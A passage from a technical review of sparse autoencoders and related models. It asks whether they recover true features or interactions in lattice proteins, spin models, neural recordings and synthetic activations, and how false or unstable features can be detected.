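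RBMs and VAEs passed this test, even without a sparsity penalty. The features they learned from the real data were clearly more important than those they learned from the shuffled data. With PCA and ICA, only a handful of features stood out. Sparse PCA and the autoencoders did slightly better. The researchers infer that PCA greatly underestimates how many separate patterns a protein family contains.

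Part of the difference comes from the measure of importance. In PCA, it is the variance of a component. If a site has two equally common amino acids, the direction that separates them has a variance of 0.5 whether or not the site interacts with anything. A real pattern with less variance is hard to notice among such directions. In RBMs, importance is the size of the weights, and the fields already account for variation at single sites.

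The shuffling control helps rule out links caused by noise, but it can't distinguish interactions from indirect correlations. In the three-spin chain, shuffling removes the correlations between neighbours and also the correlation of 0.58 between the end spins, s1 and s3. A false link between s1 and s3 would therefore pass the test.

### Contacts in a competing fold

Some features that don't match a contact still reflect the law. The sequences in this test adopt the chosen fold with probability above 0.995, so each is at least 199 times as likely to adopt it as any competing fold. Every competing fold must therefore have an energy higher by at least ln 199 ≈ 5.3. This gap can come from favourable contacts in the chosen fold or from unfavourable contacts in a competing fold (negative design).

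For example, sites 1 and 26 carry like charges, and they touch in a competing fold but not in the chosen one. One hidden unit of the RBM represents both strategies. It favours opposite charges at the contacts 1–18, 1–20 and 3–26, and links their signs so that sites 1 and 26 have the same charge. An earlier study found this effect with a pairwise model.

A score based only on the 28 contacts would count a pair feature on sites 1 and 26 as an error, so the precision figures in the table may be slightly too low. Sparse PCA's feature on sites 6 and 17 could conceivably have been wrongly counted as an error in the same way, but its feature on sites 17 and 21 could not. If we colour the cells of the cube black and white like a three-dimensional chessboard, each step along the chain changes colour, and only cells of different colours can be neighbours. Sites 17 and 21 are four steps apart, so they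 always have the same colour and can't touch in any of the 103,406 folds.

The RBM also learned a mistake in the simulation. One hidden unit has its largest weights on sites 5 and 22, with weaker weights on site 11 and a few others, and responds most strongly when sites 5, 11 and 22 all contain the amino acid cysteine. In a real protein a cysteine can form only one disulfide bond, but the simulated energies allow several. This is good evidence that the RBM recovered the interactions that generated its data, not just biologically plausible ones.

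### Limits of the comparison

All these results come from a single fold. The table gives one count per method, with no spread across training runs, and the counts depend on the rule that a site must reach half of the largest weight. Matching the methods on sparsity was a sensible way to compare them, but it may not have given each method its best setting. Tubiana and colleagues have published several papers on RBMs, so they probably knew how to tune them better than the alternatives. I expect careful tuning would narrow the gap somewhat, though raising sparse PCA's triplets from 13% to 89% would take a large improvement.

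The comparison also lacks a pairwise Potts model. Tubiana and colleagues (2018) report that an RBM predicts lattice-protein contacts about as well as the best pairwise methods when contacts are inferred from the whole model instead of single hidden units. The RBM's advantage is therefore that its individual features are interpretable, not that it finds contacts pairwise models miss.

The most important omission for current research is an autoencoder with sparse activity and more latents than inputs.

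### Spin models with known couplings

Spin models allow a stricter test because every coupling has a known value. Researchers who use them usually calculate the couplings that a trained RBM implies and don't try to interpret its hidden units.

*Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters* (2018) compared the couplings from a trained RBM with the true couplings between neighbours in an Ising model on an 8 × 8 grid. Decelle, Furtlehner and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring effective couplings with restricted Boltzmann machines*, found that its formula for the couplings leaves out some pairwise terms. The formula starts from variables coded as 0 and 1, but the Ising model uses −1 and +1, and converting a three-way term from one coding to the other also creates pairwise terms. An RBM trained on a finite sample always has some higher-order terms, so the omission distorts the inferred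 pairwise couplings.

Decelle and colleagues used a corrected formula to recover the interaction networks of one- and two-dimensional Ising models, including some with three-spin terms. When they used the couplings for the 0/1 coding instead, the results were unstable and often included strong interactions that don't exist. The method used to extract interactions from a model can therefore produce false positives even if the model is good.

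Their machines learned the right interactions without learning sparse weights, although each spin interacted with only a few others. They also point out that many different RBMs correspond to the same Ising model, so an individual hidden unit need not match any interaction even when the machine as a whole has all of them right. In the lattice-protein test, getting readable units depended on the sparsity penalty.

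In the later test on a ring of 51 three-state spins, Decelle and colleagues planted couplings between neighbours and 17 three-spin interactions, out of 20,825 possible triplets. The RBM learned the pairwise couplings first and the three-spin interactions later, even when the three-spin interactions were stronger. Someone who stopped training early could therefore wrongly conclude that all the interactions were pairwise.

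Some tests of this kind give the method substantial advantages that are never guaranteed with real data. *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains* (2026) simulates 100 neurons with random couplings and sets the weak ones, about half, to zero. It then ranks the inferred couplings by strength to see how well they separate real connections from absent ones. The fitted model has the same form as the simulation, its penalty matches the distribution of the true couplings, and some of its parameters are fixed at their true values.

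### Real proteins

Experiments have determined the structures of many proteins, so their contacts are known even though the full probability distribution is not. Tubiana and colleagues (2018) estimated the coupling between two sites from the RBM's probabilities, using a log-ratio like the one for the three-spin chain.

The RBM predicted contacts in 17 protein families about as well as plmDCA, a leading pairwise method, but needed much more computation. The test scored only contacts between sites at least five positions apart. More hidden units improved the predictions, but a stronger sparsity penalty made them worse, so there is a trade-off between features that people can read and accurate contact predictions.

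In real proteins, unlike the lattice proteins, common ancestry also produces correlations. Tubiana and colleagues trained an RBM on 8,062 sequences of the Kunitz domain, a protein component with 53 sites. One hidden unit had its weights concentrated on sites 45 and 49, and another on sites 11 and 35. Both pairs are in contact. A third unit picked out the sequences of a single protein, Bikunin, which is found in most mammals. Those sequences are similar because they are closely related, so the unit describes a real group but not an interaction.

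Decelle and colleagues compared an RBM with plmDCA and another pairwise method on a different family. The 50 strongest predictions of each method were all real contacts. Over the full ranking, the RBM became more accurate than the other two at the stage of training when three-site interactions appeared. It also better reproduced the three-site correlations in the training data. These had a correlation of 0.80 with the three-site correlations in sequences from the RBM, the same as for held-out natural sequences, and 0.62 with those in sequences from the pairwise model.

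Being able to generate good proteins is weaker evidence of the right interactions than one might think. Netti, Hinds and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding functional protein sequence space using high entropy generative models*, fitted four pairwise models to the enzyme chorismate mutase. One kept all the possible couplings, one kept 12.5% of them, and two kept about 3%. All four reproduced the correlations between sites about equally well. The team then made the artificial enzymes and tested them in bacteria:

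| Couplings kept | Working enzymes, 20–25% different from nature | Working enzymes, 40–45% different |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 12% |
| 12.5% | 31% | 5% |
| 3%, by removing couplings | 24% | 5% |
| 3%, by adding couplings | 32% | 13% |

Probabilistic models also have an identification problem when data are limited, because models with very different numbers of interactions can fit well and produce working enzymes. These models may well agree on the strongest couplings.

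### Brain recordings

van der Plas, Tubiana and colleagues (2023), in *Neural assemblies uncovered by generative modeling explain whole-brain activity statistics*, trained RBMs on recordings of about 41,000 neurons in each of eight zebrafish larvae. They calculated the coupling between every two neurons and combined the results into connection strengths between 50 brain regions. Other researchers had mapped the physical connections between these regions by tracing individual neurons.

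The RBM's connection strengths had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the physical map, compared with 0.26 for ordinary correlations between neurons and 0.18 for covariances. The RBM's match is clearly better but still modest. A perfect match is not expected, because a physical connection may be inactive during a 25-minute recording, and regions can influence each other indirectly.

The team also trained sparse linear VAEs, which failed to reproduce the correlations between neurons. This agrees with the lattice-protein result, although Tubiana worked on both studies. The team did not compare the connections with those from a pairwise model or a sparse autoencoder.

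### Current sparse autoencoders

No published study appears to have repeated the lattice-protein comparison with a current sparse autoencoder. The result is hard to predict from the 2019 experiment because the autoencoder would no longer need to compress the sequences. With 540 latents, it could use one for each amino acid at each site, and so reconstruct every sequence perfectly without containing any information about contacts.

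An L1 penalty would push it away from that solution, but not necessarily towards the contacts. As in the golden retriever example, the penalty would favour a single latent for two amino acids that always occurred together. Using one latent would lower the penalty by the same amount whether their sites touch or are correlated through a third site.

The closest existing tests use autoencoders trained on the activations of a network rather than on the data themselves. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaced the activations of ESM2, a language model for proteins, with an autoencoder's reconstructions, and contact predictions remained about as accurate. The reconstructions therefore preserve the information about contacts, but any dictionary that reconstructs the activations well would pass this test. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model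 Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) examined the more relevant question of whether individual latents correspond to local geometry, using 10,240 latents for a small version of ESM2.

*PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studied Boltz-2, a structure-prediction network that keeps a separate vector for every pair of sites. The autoencoder rebuilds the vector for sites i and j by adding a part that depends on i to a part that depends on j, so it can't represent some simple patterns of contact. Suppose site 1 touches site 3 and site 2 touches site 4, but 1 doesn't touch 4 and 2 doesn't touch 3. A signal that is 1 for contacts and 0 otherwise adds up to 2 over the first two pairs and 0 over the other two. The autoencoder's totals for these two sets of pairs are always equal, because both add the same four parts. The researchers scored their features against database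 annotations such as active sites, which don't require information about specific pairs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability and Causal Feature Steering of Neural Quantum States* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a transformer that represents the quantum state of a system of spins. Some latents correlated strongly with physical observables. These correlations do not establish that a latent matches a coupling between spins, because an observable can be a property of the whole system.

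The most direct test against known interactions comes from genetics. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on Geneformer, a network that learned from the gene activity of about 30 million cells. The test used experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. Of these genes, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that control other genes, and a database lists their known targets. Suppressing a gene usually changed at least one latent, but the changed latents matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors.

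Kendiukhov then retrained the autoencoders on cells from more tissues. The number of matches rose to five, but none of the original three was among them, so the successes may be mostly due to chance. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer itself has learned which genes are active together but little about which genes control which. That is plausible, and an earlier study of the network's attention weights reached a similar conclusion. But the retraining changed only the data, not the type of autoencoder or its settings, so it cannot rule out that Geneformer contains the regulatory information and the autoencoder fails to extract it.

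## Do sparse autoencoders recover features planted in synthetic activations?

In Kendiukhov's gene experiment, the missing information may never have been in the network. Synthetic activations avoid this problem because the researcher builds them from known features, choosing the feature directions, deciding when each feature is on, and adding up the active ones. The data also satisfy the main assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that features are directions that add together.

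Even so, recovery is usually partial. Some failures, such as absorption, occur only when features depend on each other. Others, such as failing to recover rare features and errors from packing many features into few dimensions, occur even when features are independent.

### A benchmark with correlation and hierarchy

The largest of these tests is SynthSAEBench, in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. For each data point, the program draws one number per feature from a correlated Gaussian distribution and switches on the features whose numbers exceed their thresholds. The most common feature has a probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. The 16,384 features include 10,880 arranged in 128 trees, where a child can be on only if its parent is on, and at most one child of each parent can be on at a time. An average data point has 34 features on.

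Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five autoencoder designs, each with 4,096 latents, and varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45. The Matryoshka design achieved the best F1, about 0.88. More active latents meant higher recall but lower precision. They also trained supervised probes, which are linear classifiers that learn from labels showing when each feature is on. The probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders missed.

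The two scores are not strictly comparable. The probes covered only the 4,096 most common features, and each had its own tuned threshold, whereas a latent counted as on whenever it was above zero. But each latent was scored against the true feature it most resembled, so features that the autoencoder missed altogether did not lower its F1.

Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly, because it exploits the overlap between them. The evidence is an experiment in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions, and this raised Matching Pursuit's explained variance, though it lowered that of the other designs. Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell.

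Strengthening the random correlations between features generally increased explained variance and slightly lowered F1. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that superposition and hierarchy matter more than these correlations. None of their ablations removed the hierarchy, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall it causes. The shortage of latents also matters, and they chose it deliberately because autoencoders for language models probably have too few latents as well.

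Another ablation made the strength of each feature more variable, which improved MCC and lowered F1 for every design. The autoencoders got better at finding the features' directions but worse at detecting when a feature was on, because weak activations became harder to distinguish from interference.

### Independent features in a crowded space

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 independent features and autoencoders with 3,200 latents, which removed both the dependence between features and the shortage of latents. The target of 20 active latents matched the true average number of active features. The space had only 100 dimensions, so the features overlapped heavily.

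In the simpler version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK autoencoder, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active latents for each data point leaves less room for alternative solutions.

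In the other version, the most common features appeared about once in 16 data points and the rarest about once in 316,000. Here TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, as mentioned earlier. The recovered features were almost all common ones. The result looks less bad if we weight features by how often they occur, because the most common 7–9% account for 50–59% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Squared error weights features in much the same way, so a latent for a very rare feature hardly reduces the loss, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for a rare but important feature.

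Differences in frequency cannot explain the failures in the data where all features were equally common. Crowding probably contributes. A data point of length L typically has a projection of about L/√n onto an unrelated direction in n dimensions. For these data, that projection is 0.48, nearly half the strength of an average feature. In SynthSAEBench, it is about 1, compared with average feature strengths of 4 to 5.

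Crowding makes it hard to detect features even with the correct dictionary. By a rough calculation, if an encoder measured how well a data point matched each of the 3,200 true directions and kept the 20 best matches, only about a third of those features would actually be present. TopK's 99.9% refers to directions, so it doesn't measure how often the right latents were on.

TopK's advantage may also not be general. Korznikov and colleagues call it an artefact of the simplified setting, because TopK had no similar advantage over random baselines on real activations. But when they trained the same four designs on SynthSAEBench, TopK again found the best directions. For TopK, the average similarity between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 with k = 20 and 0.83 with k = 100, while the other designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. Matryoshka did worst, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso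 had found it best on the same benchmark. The two teams used different scores, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so the ranking remains unsettled.

The older L1 design can fail on independent features too. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) planted 256 features in 64 dimensions. When all the features were independent, about eight were active at a time. The experiment varied the penalty, the number of latents, and the share of features in parent–child pairs, which ranged from none to all. It consisted of 200 runs under a protocol fixed in advance and 3,300 with a faster training method.

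No run recovered all the features. In the best setting, only 4.6% of features had their own latent with a similarity of at least 0.95. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but in the 200 main runs the latents were on 10 to 28 times as often as the true features. Hierarchy made little difference. Plascencia doubled the training time in one setting, with almost no effect. Doubling the number of latents from 256 to 512 helped more, raising the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6% in one setting.

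The conclusion is limited because these penalties were weak. With Plascencia's loss, the strongest penalty reduces a lone latent by only 0.01, while the true strengths lie between 1 and 2. Much stronger penalties might have produced sparser codes, although the match with the true features was already getting worse at the strongest penalties tested. Choi and colleagues' ReLU autoencoders reached a similarity of 0.98 with the same ratio of four features per dimension, so the ratio alone does not determine the outcome.

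### Hedging: one latent for two features

A small example shows how a shortage of latents can distort even the features an autoencoder finds. The data contain two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, each with strength 1. f2 is on in half of the data points that contain f1, and never on its own. The nonzero data points are therefore (1, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers. The autoencoder has one latent, no bias and no sparsity penalty.

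For any direction d of length 1, the best reconstruction is the projection of the data point onto d. The best direction is therefore the one with the largest average squared projection. This is the leading eigenvector of the matrix of average products,

| | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | ½ |
| f2 | ½ | ½ |

which is about (0.85, 0.53). Its average squared error is 0.19 per nonzero data point. The error would be 0.5 for f1 alone and 0.25 for the direction of f1 + f2. The best direction is neither of the true features, and more data or longer training would not change that.

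Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this mixing hedging. They trained autoencoders with a single latent and a bias on two features, where f1 was the more common or the parent:

| Relation between the features | What the latent learned |
|---|---|
| Independent | f1 only |
| f2 occurs only with f1 | f1 plus about a quarter as much f2 |
| Positively correlated | A mixture if the L1 penalty is weak, f1 only if it is strong |
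| Negatively correlated | f1 minus some f2 |

Without a decoder bias, even independent features mix. If f1 is on 25% of the time and f2 is independently on 20% of the time, the best direction is again (0.85, 0.53), because both features have positive averages. A decoder bias can account for the averages, leaving only the covariance, which is zero for independent features. In the experiment, the bias learned f2 with a strength of 0.2, which is f2's average.

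A bias does not prevent hedging between a parent and its child, because their covariance is positive. In the worked example, if f1 is on in a quarter of all data points, adding a bias only moves the best direction to (0.83, 0.55). So for autoencoders with a bias, this kind of hedging does depend on correlation between features.

More latents should reduce hedging. Chanin and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders and measuring how far the old latents' directions shifted along the new latents' directions. If the old latents had absorbed nothing from the missing features, the shift should have been no larger than chance. The shift was largest for narrow autoencoders, but it remained above chance even with 65,536 latents.

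### Absorption, splitting and merging

With a second latent, the autoencoder in the example can reconstruct the data perfectly. An L1 penalty then favours absorption, as in the golden retriever example, because the average total activity falls from 1.5 to 1.21 if the second latent represents f1 and f2 combined.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, produced feature absorption using four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 autoencoder with four latents. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent still had the right direction but switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent mixed the directions of both features. The autoencoder still recovered the other two features, which were independent.

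Absorption and hedging therefore have different causes. Hedging occurs when there are too few latents, because it reduces reconstruction error, and it affects the encoder and decoder alike. When there are enough latents, absorption can still occur because it reduces activity, and it makes the parent's encoder differ from its decoder. A narrower autoencoder has less absorption but more hedging. Matryoshka autoencoders have the same trade-off, since their small inner groups behave like narrow autoencoders.

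In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that TopK, like L1, favours absorption because one combined latent can replace two. For TopK, the replacement is exact only if the parent and child strengths always have the same ratio. Otherwise, the parent's latent must also be active to make up the difference, so the number of active latents doesn't fall. The L1 saving depends less on this ratio. If the parent has strength a and the child a smaller strength b, separate latents have a total activity of a + b, while the absorbed version has a + 0.41b.

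When feature strengths are fixed, the data cannot show whether absorption is a mistake. A process with a parent f1 and a child f2 produces the points f1 and f1 + f2, and so does a process with two mutually exclusive features in the directions f1 and f1 + f2. If the two processes produce these points with the same frequencies, no method that uses only the activations can tell them apart. Varying strengths would help, as would evidence about how the network uses each direction.

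In splitting, several latents divide up one feature. Chanin and colleagues found an example in one of Google's public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, which had separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". They do not consider this kind of splitting necessarily harmful, since both latents are easy to identify.

An L1 penalty can cause splitting without any dependence between features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that when a feature occupies several dimensions, an extra direction can lower the loss even if the existing directions already span the feature. For example, suppose a feature can point anywhere between two perpendicular directions. With one latent for each direction, a point of length 1 halfway between them has a total activity of 1.41. Adding a latent for the diagonal reduces this to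 1, and further latents would lower the total activity of other points.

In merging, the opposite of splitting, one latent represents several features. It too can happen without dependence between the features, because training gets stuck. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two features that almost never occur together, two latents, and TopK with k = 1. If the first latent responds more strongly than the second to both features, the second never switches on and so receives no gradient. The first then learns a weighted average of the two directions. A better solution exists, but training cannot reach it in small steps.

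The terminology is inconsistent. Tang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, while Plascencia uses "merging" for the combined parent–child latent that Chanin and colleagues call absorption. By Plascencia's definition, none of the 3,500 runs contained a merged latent, even when every feature belonged to a parent–child pair. In theory, the optimal dictionary for a two-feature case contains such latents. Most of the latents in these runs did not closely match any true feature, so the absence of merging does not mean that the autoencoders recovered the planted features.

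### The wrong number of active latents

An autoencoder with the right number of latents can also mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. The first was correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents recovered all five features.

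With an average of 1.8, training started at the correct dictionary but moved away from it. The latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature, positive when the correlation was positive and negative when it was negative. These four latents did not acquire components of one another's features.

In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were active per input. Limiting the autoencoder to an average of 5 active latents corrupted every latent. Setting the limit to 18 also mixed features in some latents, but many remained correct. At 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Someone comparing autoencoders by reconstruction at a fixed sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is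 not even a local minimum of the squared error.

It seems safer to start with too many active latents than too few. When training began with an average of 20 and gradually moved to 11, the autoencoder still found the correct features. When it began with 2, many latents were still wrong at the end. The SynthSAEBench results of Korznikov and colleagues fit this pattern. With a true average of 34, all four designs found better directions at k = 100 than at k = 20.

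In the five-feature test, the mixing followed the correlations, but a strict limit on active latents can also mix independent features. Suppose two perpendicular features, f1 and f2, each have strength 1 and are independently on half the time. The autoencoder is a TopK model with two latents, no bias and k = 1. The correct dictionary has an average squared error of 0.25, because it misses one feature whenever both are on. Keeping f1 but replacing f2 with (0.53, 0.85) reduces the error to 0.10, because the second latent then covers data points with f2 alone and those with both features.

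### When theory guarantees recovery

*Sparse but Wrong* cites a classical theorem by Donoho and Elad that gives a condition under which a data point's sparse code is unique, assuming the dictionary is known. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two dictionary directions. If a data point has a code with fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 nonzero entries, no other code for that point is as sparse.

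This guarantee is far too weak for SynthSAEBench. The benchmark's average feature has a similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, so μ is at least that large. The theorem therefore covers at most three active features, while the average data point has 34. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so recovery may still be possible with more active features.

Recovery is harder when the dictionary must also be learned. If the dictionary has only as many directions as dimensions, some algorithms provably recover the true directions under suitable conditions. *Sparse but Wrong* cites a result by Wu and Yu for dictionaries with superposition, which allows more active features, on the order of 1/μ². But the result establishes only local identifiability, which means that the true dictionary is the best among similar dictionaries. A very different dictionary could still be better,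 or training could fail to reach the true one.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, published at ICLR 2026, studies autoencoders directly. It assumes independent features, the same weights for encoding and decoding, no biases and no activity penalty. If there are enough latents and the overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, then the true directions are an optimal solution. The latents can still be wrong, because features that are on together interfere:

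| Arrangement of directions | True strengths | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| One separate feature and two in opposite directions | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| Three at 120° | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

The paper calls these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing. In the first row, the strongest feature gets a smaller latent than the weakest one. Part of the error is unavoidable, because two opposite features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 leave only 0.2 in the activation, and no method can recover the original values from that number alone. In the second row, a search for the sparsest code would return about 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which is better than the encoder's output but still wrong.

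If features are so rare that almost no data point contains two of them, the interference disappears. The paper proves that the true directions are then optimal and the latents are correct, provided that no two directions have a positive dot product. This condition is restrictive because a space of n dimensions can hold at most 2n such directions. The limit is 1,536 for SynthSAEBench and 200 for the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, and both have far more features than that.

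The paper also states that the true directions are the only optimum when there are as many latents as features. With ReLU latents, this cannot be true for every arrangement of features the paper allows. Suppose four features in a plane point north, east, south and west. A dictionary rotated by 45° contains none of these directions, but it reconstructs every point in the plane perfectly. For example, it reconstructs the north feature as 0.71 times north-east plus 0.71 times north-west. An L1 penalty would favour the correct dictionary, because the rotated one uses a total activity of 1.41 to reconstruct a feature of strength 1.

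Tang and colleagues prove that, for extremely sparse features, an autoencoder's loss is near its minimum if and only if it perfectly reconstructs each feature when that feature is active alone. The rotated dictionary also satisfies this condition, so a near-optimal loss doesn't guarantee that each feature has its own latent.

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, from ICML 2026, analyses the population objective, the loss averaged over the whole distribution, to identify which failures would remain with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In its model, this objective can already favour merging and splitting. Absorption arises as the autoencoder selects directions one after another, because each selection changes what is left for later directions to explain. Different random starts can therefore lead to different dictionaries.

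The paper also proves that a latent can recover a feature's direction without recovering when the feature is on, or the reverse. The two coincide only under special conditions, such as when a single feature dominates each event that a latent detects. Even if the objective favours the right direction, a latent with one ReLU may be unable to represent the rule for when it should switch on.

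## How can false and uninterpretable features be detected?

Researchers cannot measure precision or recall on a trained language model because it has no planted features to compare against. They can instead test learned features against a null hypothesis, a specific account of how such features could arise without matching anything the network learned. In the lattice-protein study, shuffled sequences represented the null hypothesis that sites vary independently. For language models, researchers have used random directions, untrained networks, new random seeds and synthetic copies of latents, each of which catches a different kind of error.

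An uninterpretable feature may match something real that nobody has yet understood, so it is not necessarily a false positive. The most common score, automated interpretability, measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it. A high score shows that the description fits, but not that the network uses the feature.

### Random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the standard scores depend on learned features at all. They trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted versions. The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, so only the encoder learns. The frozen encoder has random weights that fix what each latent responds to, so only the thresholds and the decoder learn. The soft-frozen decoder has directions that can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction.

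If a score required learned features, all three should do much worse than a fully trained autoencoder. In the main results on Gemma-2-2B, the trained autoencoder scored only slightly higher on interpretability (0.90 against 0.87) and sparse probing (0.72 against 0.69), and slightly lower on causal editing (0.72 against 0.73). Sparse probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept, such as positive sentiment, from the single most relevant latent, and guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still report that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

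The headline figures for probing and editing come from different baselines. The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active latents, averaged over three seeds:

| Version | Gemma: explained variance | Gemma: probing | Gemma: editing | Llama: explained variance | Llama: probing | Llama: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
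| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

On Gemma, no baseline matched the trained autoencoder on both tasks. The frozen encoder also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Across all models and designs, the fully trained version was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on explained variance. Because each version had only three seeds, the other 19 comparisons are only weak evidence that the two versions are equally good.

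The nearly equal editing scores on Llama-3-8B contain little information. An edit that changed nothing would fail on the chosen fact and succeed on all the others, for a score of about 0.5. One frozen autoencoder on Llama scored 0.485, even though it explained none of the variance and probes on its latents performed at chance.

The soft-frozen decoder does not represent random directions well because training still shapes it. Requiring a similarity of 0.8 to the starting direction lets a direction turn by up to 37°. If a true feature f is perpendicular to the starting direction d0, training can reach 0.8 d0 + 0.6 f, which has a similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder is also trained without constraint, so a latent can learn exactly when to activate.

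Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of falling within the permitted range of any starting direction. That rules out an exact match, but a similarity of 0.6 remains possible. Their ablation suggests that training the directions matters for editing. Raising the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and freezing the same kind of random directions completely lowered it to 0.56.

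The other two baselines also depend on training. The frozen decoder has a trained encoder, and the frozen encoder receives activations from a trained network. Among 73,728 random projections of those activations, some will track almost any common concept by chance. A high baseline score therefore shows that the metric cannot validate the frozen component, but it doesn't show whether the trained autoencoder's features are right. Korznikov and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap for each metric.

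### Untrained networks

Features might also reflect only the text or the architecture, rather than anything the network learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the original networks and on copies with random weights. As a control, they gave the trained network a random vector for each token, drawing a new one even when a token was repeated.

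For the largest model, interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models, which fits earlier work on one-layer networks, where the score distinguished trained networks from random ones.

This is probably because a random network still receives the same input whenever a word recurs. A latent that responds only to the word "lion" is therefore easy to describe correctly. Such a feature is false only if someone presents it as evidence of what the network learned.

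Heap and colleagues found a measure that does distinguish trained networks from random ones. They calculated the entropy of each latent's activity across tokens, which is low when a latent responds to one or two tokens and high when it responds to many. In trained networks the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random networks it was usually lower and did not rise this way. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the noise control had high entropy too.

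These are averages over 100 latents per autoencoder, so similar scores don't mean that the trained network's features are all trivial.

### Different random seeds

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights as well as on the data and training objective. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed and matched their latents one to one. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same match, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, two autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. The figure was 30% for autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B.

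Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Shared features had higher interpretability scores on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.87, although its match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

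In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared across runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the stable ones still damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

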